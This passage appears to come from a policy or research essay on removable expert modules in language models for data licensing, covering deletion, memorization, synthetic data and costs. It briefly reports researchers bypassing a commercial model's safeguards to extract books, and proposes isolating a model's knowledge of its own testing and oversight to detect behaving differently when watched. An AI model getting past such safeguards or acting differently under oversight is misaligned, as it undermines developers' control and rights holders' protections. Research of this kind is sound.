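Suppose the model alone gives "respiratory" a probability of 0.05, and the nearest passages in the newspaper archive give it 0.6. If λ, the weight on the retrieved passages, is 0.3, the combined probability is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215. If the developer deletes the archive and no other stored passage is close, the probability returns to 0.05.

On average across 14 kinds of text, the database closed 90% of the gap in perplexity between SILO and Pythia, a similar-sized model trained mostly on legally riskier text. Deleting an article or a publisher's entire collection from the database removes its influence completely, because the model's weights were not trained on that text. The system can also trace a prediction to the passages behind it, which would help developers pay publishers according to how much their text is used.

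But SILO has to search its database for every token, and Min and colleagues tested it mainly on predicting text. SILO may do less well on tasks that require combining information from thousands of articles. The database also contains the articles themselves, and *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) warns that retrieval can make such text more directly accessible.

*Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) introduces limited memory language models, which use a database of facts instead of passages. In the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", the training program inserts a database query before the date and leaves the date out of the loss, so the model learns to look it up. A version with 382 million parameters scored 31.9 on a test of factual accuracy in biographies, compared with 14.0 for an ordinary model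 of the same size and 34.0 for Llama-2 7B.

After Zhao and colleagues deleted database entries about invented authors, they could not statistically distinguish the model from one that had never learned about those authors. This is weaker than deletion from SILO because the model still trains on the rest of each sentence. In another test, the model correctly completed 38.5% of short factual statements with the database disconnected, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model. If a publisher withdrew, its recorded facts would be removed, but its prose would still influence the model.

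### Adapters, filters and renewal

A developer could give each source a LoRA adapter, which did about as well as GRAM when used alone. It could also fine-tune a complete copy of the model for each source, but would then have to store and run all the copies.

Filtering the model's output is a less expensive but weaker protection. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract books from four commercial models despite their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost entire books in some cases after the researchers bypassed its restrictions. Later systems may have better filters, but a filter doesn't change the model's weights.

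The developer can also simply renew the licence.

### What one licence might be worth

A rough calculation shows when a removable expert would pay for itself. It rests on these assumptions:

- The newspaper charges $50 million a year for three years. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI works out to about that much per year, according to The Media Copilot.
- The developer trains a new model from scratch every year, at a cost of $500 million each.
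- When the licence ends, the current model has six months left in service.
- The contract requires the developer to stop using any model that still contains the archive.
- There is a 20% chance that the two sides fail to agree on a long renewal.

| Response when the licence ends | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|
| Retrain the current model without the archive | $500 million |
| Extend the licence for six months at the old rate | $25 million |
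| Delete the archive's expert | Nothing at that point, but perhaps $60 million in extra training over the three years |

The $60 million estimate is based on GRAM, whose 800-million-parameter model predicted general text about as well as an ordinary model that had completed 96% of its training. Closing that gap would take roughly 4% more compute, which would cost $20 million for each of three models.

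The expert saves the developer $25 million if the talks fail, so with a 20% chance of failure its expected value is $5 million. Training the three models costs $1.5 billion in total, so separation would be worthwhile only if it added less than about 0.3% to that cost. If it added 4%, the developer would need twelve licensors of this size to break even, even with no extra cost for additional experts.

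A discount would change the result. If the newspaper took 10% off its price in return for the right to withdraw, the developer would save another $15 million, and three such licensors would be enough. The cost of separation is just as uncertain, and FlexOlmo's equal-compute comparison suggests it may be close to zero.

The newspaper might also demand far more than $25 million for the extension, knowing that the developer would otherwise have to retrain its model or retire it while it was still profitable. A removable expert would protect the developer from this, but so would a clause in the original contract, with no engineering required, that let the developer keep running any model trained during the term.

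Retraining a small model is cheap. FlexOlmo's public model took about 37,000 GPU-hours to train, or $110,000 at an assumed $3 an hour, which is 0.2% of the newspaper's annual fee. A removable expert would be most valuable in a model that is expensive to train and stays in service for many years, such as one built into certified medical equipment. Frontier models are expensive to train, but developers usually replace them much sooner than that.

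### Copies that no label catches

All these calculations assume that deleting the expert removes the archive. Stray copies on the web can undermine even a full retraining.

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and retrained the model from scratch. The new model could still finish about 40% of them.

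Many of the passages had survived in slightly altered copies or shorter fragments. Others were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without memorizing them. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. The first model had already memorized these passages, and memorized passages tend to have many copies, so the share would probably be much lower for an ordinary news article.

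A publisher could delete its expert, find that the model still recites a famous article, and suspect the developer of cheating. The licence would need to specify how thoroughly the developer must search for copies and how closely a text must match to count as a copy.

GRAM's absorption might help with the copies a search misses. FlexOlmo's experts can't help with these, because the public model finishes training before the experts exist. A developer therefore has to choose between a design with exact removal, which depends on finding the copies, and one that tolerates some missed copies but gives no guarantee.

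### Synthetic text from older models

Developers now train on large amounts of text written by other models. For Arcee's Trinity Large, a data company generated more than 8 trillion tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). A rephrased news article still contains the original's reporting but may share few of its phrases, so a search for copies would miss it.

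A developer that records the source page of each rewritten text can train the newspaper's expert on those texts too. No such record exists when the knowledge comes from another company's model. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes synthetic training data that the model's developers produced partly with other organizations' open models. If one of those models had been trained on the newspaper's archive, some of the newspaper's reporting could reach a company that had never dealt with the newspaper.

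How much of one model's training data reaches the next depends on whether one counts exposure or verbatim memorization. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that a model able to recite its training data will expose any model trained on its outputs to that data. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, found that little verbatim memorization carries over. They trained a large teacher on a million web passages, then trained a smaller student on the same passages to match the teacher's probabilities. The student memorized only 18 of the 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorized and an ordinary small model had not. A student trained on text the teacher wrote, as with synthetic data, memorized 2.7 times as many such passages as one trained to match the teacher's probabilities.

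The student model was given the original passages, so the experiment doesn't measure what a student learns about text it was not given. It also counts only recited text, not facts, which can survive however many times a passage is reworded.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) applied unlearning to a model, then trained a new, randomly initialized model to imitate it. The new model learned the wanted abilities but not the ones targeted by unlearning. A developer could similarly delete the newspaper's expert before using a model to generate training data, but would still have to find and discard any text the model had generated before the deletion.

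The choice of source material also matters. *It's All Training* (2026) describes an entirely synthetic training set built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A model trained on it declined to answer questions about 67% of the people and things outside those articles, compared with 7% for a model trained on web text. The first model answered questions about the remaining third, either by guessing or because the models that wrote its training text had included information from outside the articles.

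### Data that can't leave its owner

The first step of the argument is much stronger for hospitals and banks, because privacy law may prevent them from handing over their records however much a developer offers. National projects such as Danish Foundation Models have a similar motive. Sewon Min, one of FlexOlmo's designers, told Ai2 that decentralized training is becoming "a practical necessity" as frontier models grow more expensive.

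FlexOlmo's method requires each data owner to have a copy of the public model. A frontier developer that keeps its weights secret would have to send them to every participating owner, such as a hospital, or arrange for training on hardware that both sides trust. Developers who already publish their weights don't have this problem. The prospect of using data that owners won't share is therefore more likely to bring removable experts into open models than into the most capable closed ones.

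A hospital also has simpler options. It can fine-tune an open model for its own use, or let a model search its records on its own computers. It needs something like FlexOlmo only if it wants to share with other institutions what its model has learned.

### Selling different knowledge to different customers

A developer could charge some customers for knowledge that others can't use. Shi and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant whose suggestions should depend on which of a company's private files an engineer may read. But for many companies, a search tool that enforces file permissions could control access this way without special training.

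Dual-use knowledge is a better fit for removable modules. Anthropic explains that developers now restrict it with refusal training and classifiers, which are hard to make robust without also blocking harmless requests. A vaccine laboratory might pay for a model that answers its questions reliably, but the developer could already offer this by relaxing the filters for that customer, so the laboratory's payment alone doesn't justify using GRAM. With GRAM, everyone else would also get a model with less virology in it to extract, but the developer would have to value that safety benefit for its own sake.

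### Why a licensing expert makes a poor safety module

Licensing data and keeping dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse it call for different modules, but the last step of the argument relies on a model built for the first purpose also being able to serve the second.

| | Licensing | Preventing misuse |
|---|---|---|
| What has to go | One owner's text | A dangerous subject, whoever wrote about it |
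| The same facts from another source | Usually acceptable | Still dangerous |
| Main test | Whether the model recites the text, or ever trained on it | Whether fine-tuning brings the knowledge back |
| Number of modules | Possibly hundreds | A few |
| Normal setting | On until the licence ends | Off for most users |

Borkar and colleagues' experiment with OLMo-2 models shows that the two tests can give very different results. The teacher could reproduce 8.9% of the training passages verbatim and the student only 0.09%, yet the student closed 88% of the gap in loss between an ordinary model of its size and the teacher. That student might satisfy a publisher worried about copying. But if the passages had been instructions for growing a dangerous virus, it would be nearly useless as a safeguard, because it would still have much of what the teacher had learned, even without the wording.

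Most publishers' text isn't hazardous, so deleting a newspaper's archive, for example, does nothing to prevent the misuse of biology. A scientific publisher may own virology papers, but if it withdrew them, other experts would still have been trained on open-access papers and textbooks on the same subject.

A developer could label text by both owner and subject. With 100 owners and four dangerous subjects, it would need up to 100 general modules and 400 hazardous ones, though many of the 400 would be empty. To switch off virology, the developer would have to switch off every owner's virology module. Each module would have little text to train on, and dozens might have to run together for a vetted laboratory, whereas GRAM's largest test combined four.

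After a licence ends, the developer still benefits from any general skill that training on the archive left in the shared parameters, so it has reason to choose the loosest separation the contract allows. That could easily be a design in which a little fine-tuning restores the removed knowledge.

*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* suggests separating what a model knows about how it is tested and overseen, so that researchers can switch this knowledge off and see whether the model behaves differently. A developer's internal documents about testing and oversight have a single owner and are easy to label. The developer could train a FlexOlmo-style expert on them and remove their influence exactly by deleting the expert, although the rest of the model would retain what it learned from published research on the same tests.

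Licensing could also help indirectly by paying for work that safety modules need. A developer that kept each publisher's data in a separate module would have to record where each document came from, write training software that updates only chosen parameters, and find a form of post-training that keeps the modules separate. It would then have done much of the work needed to put GRAM into production.
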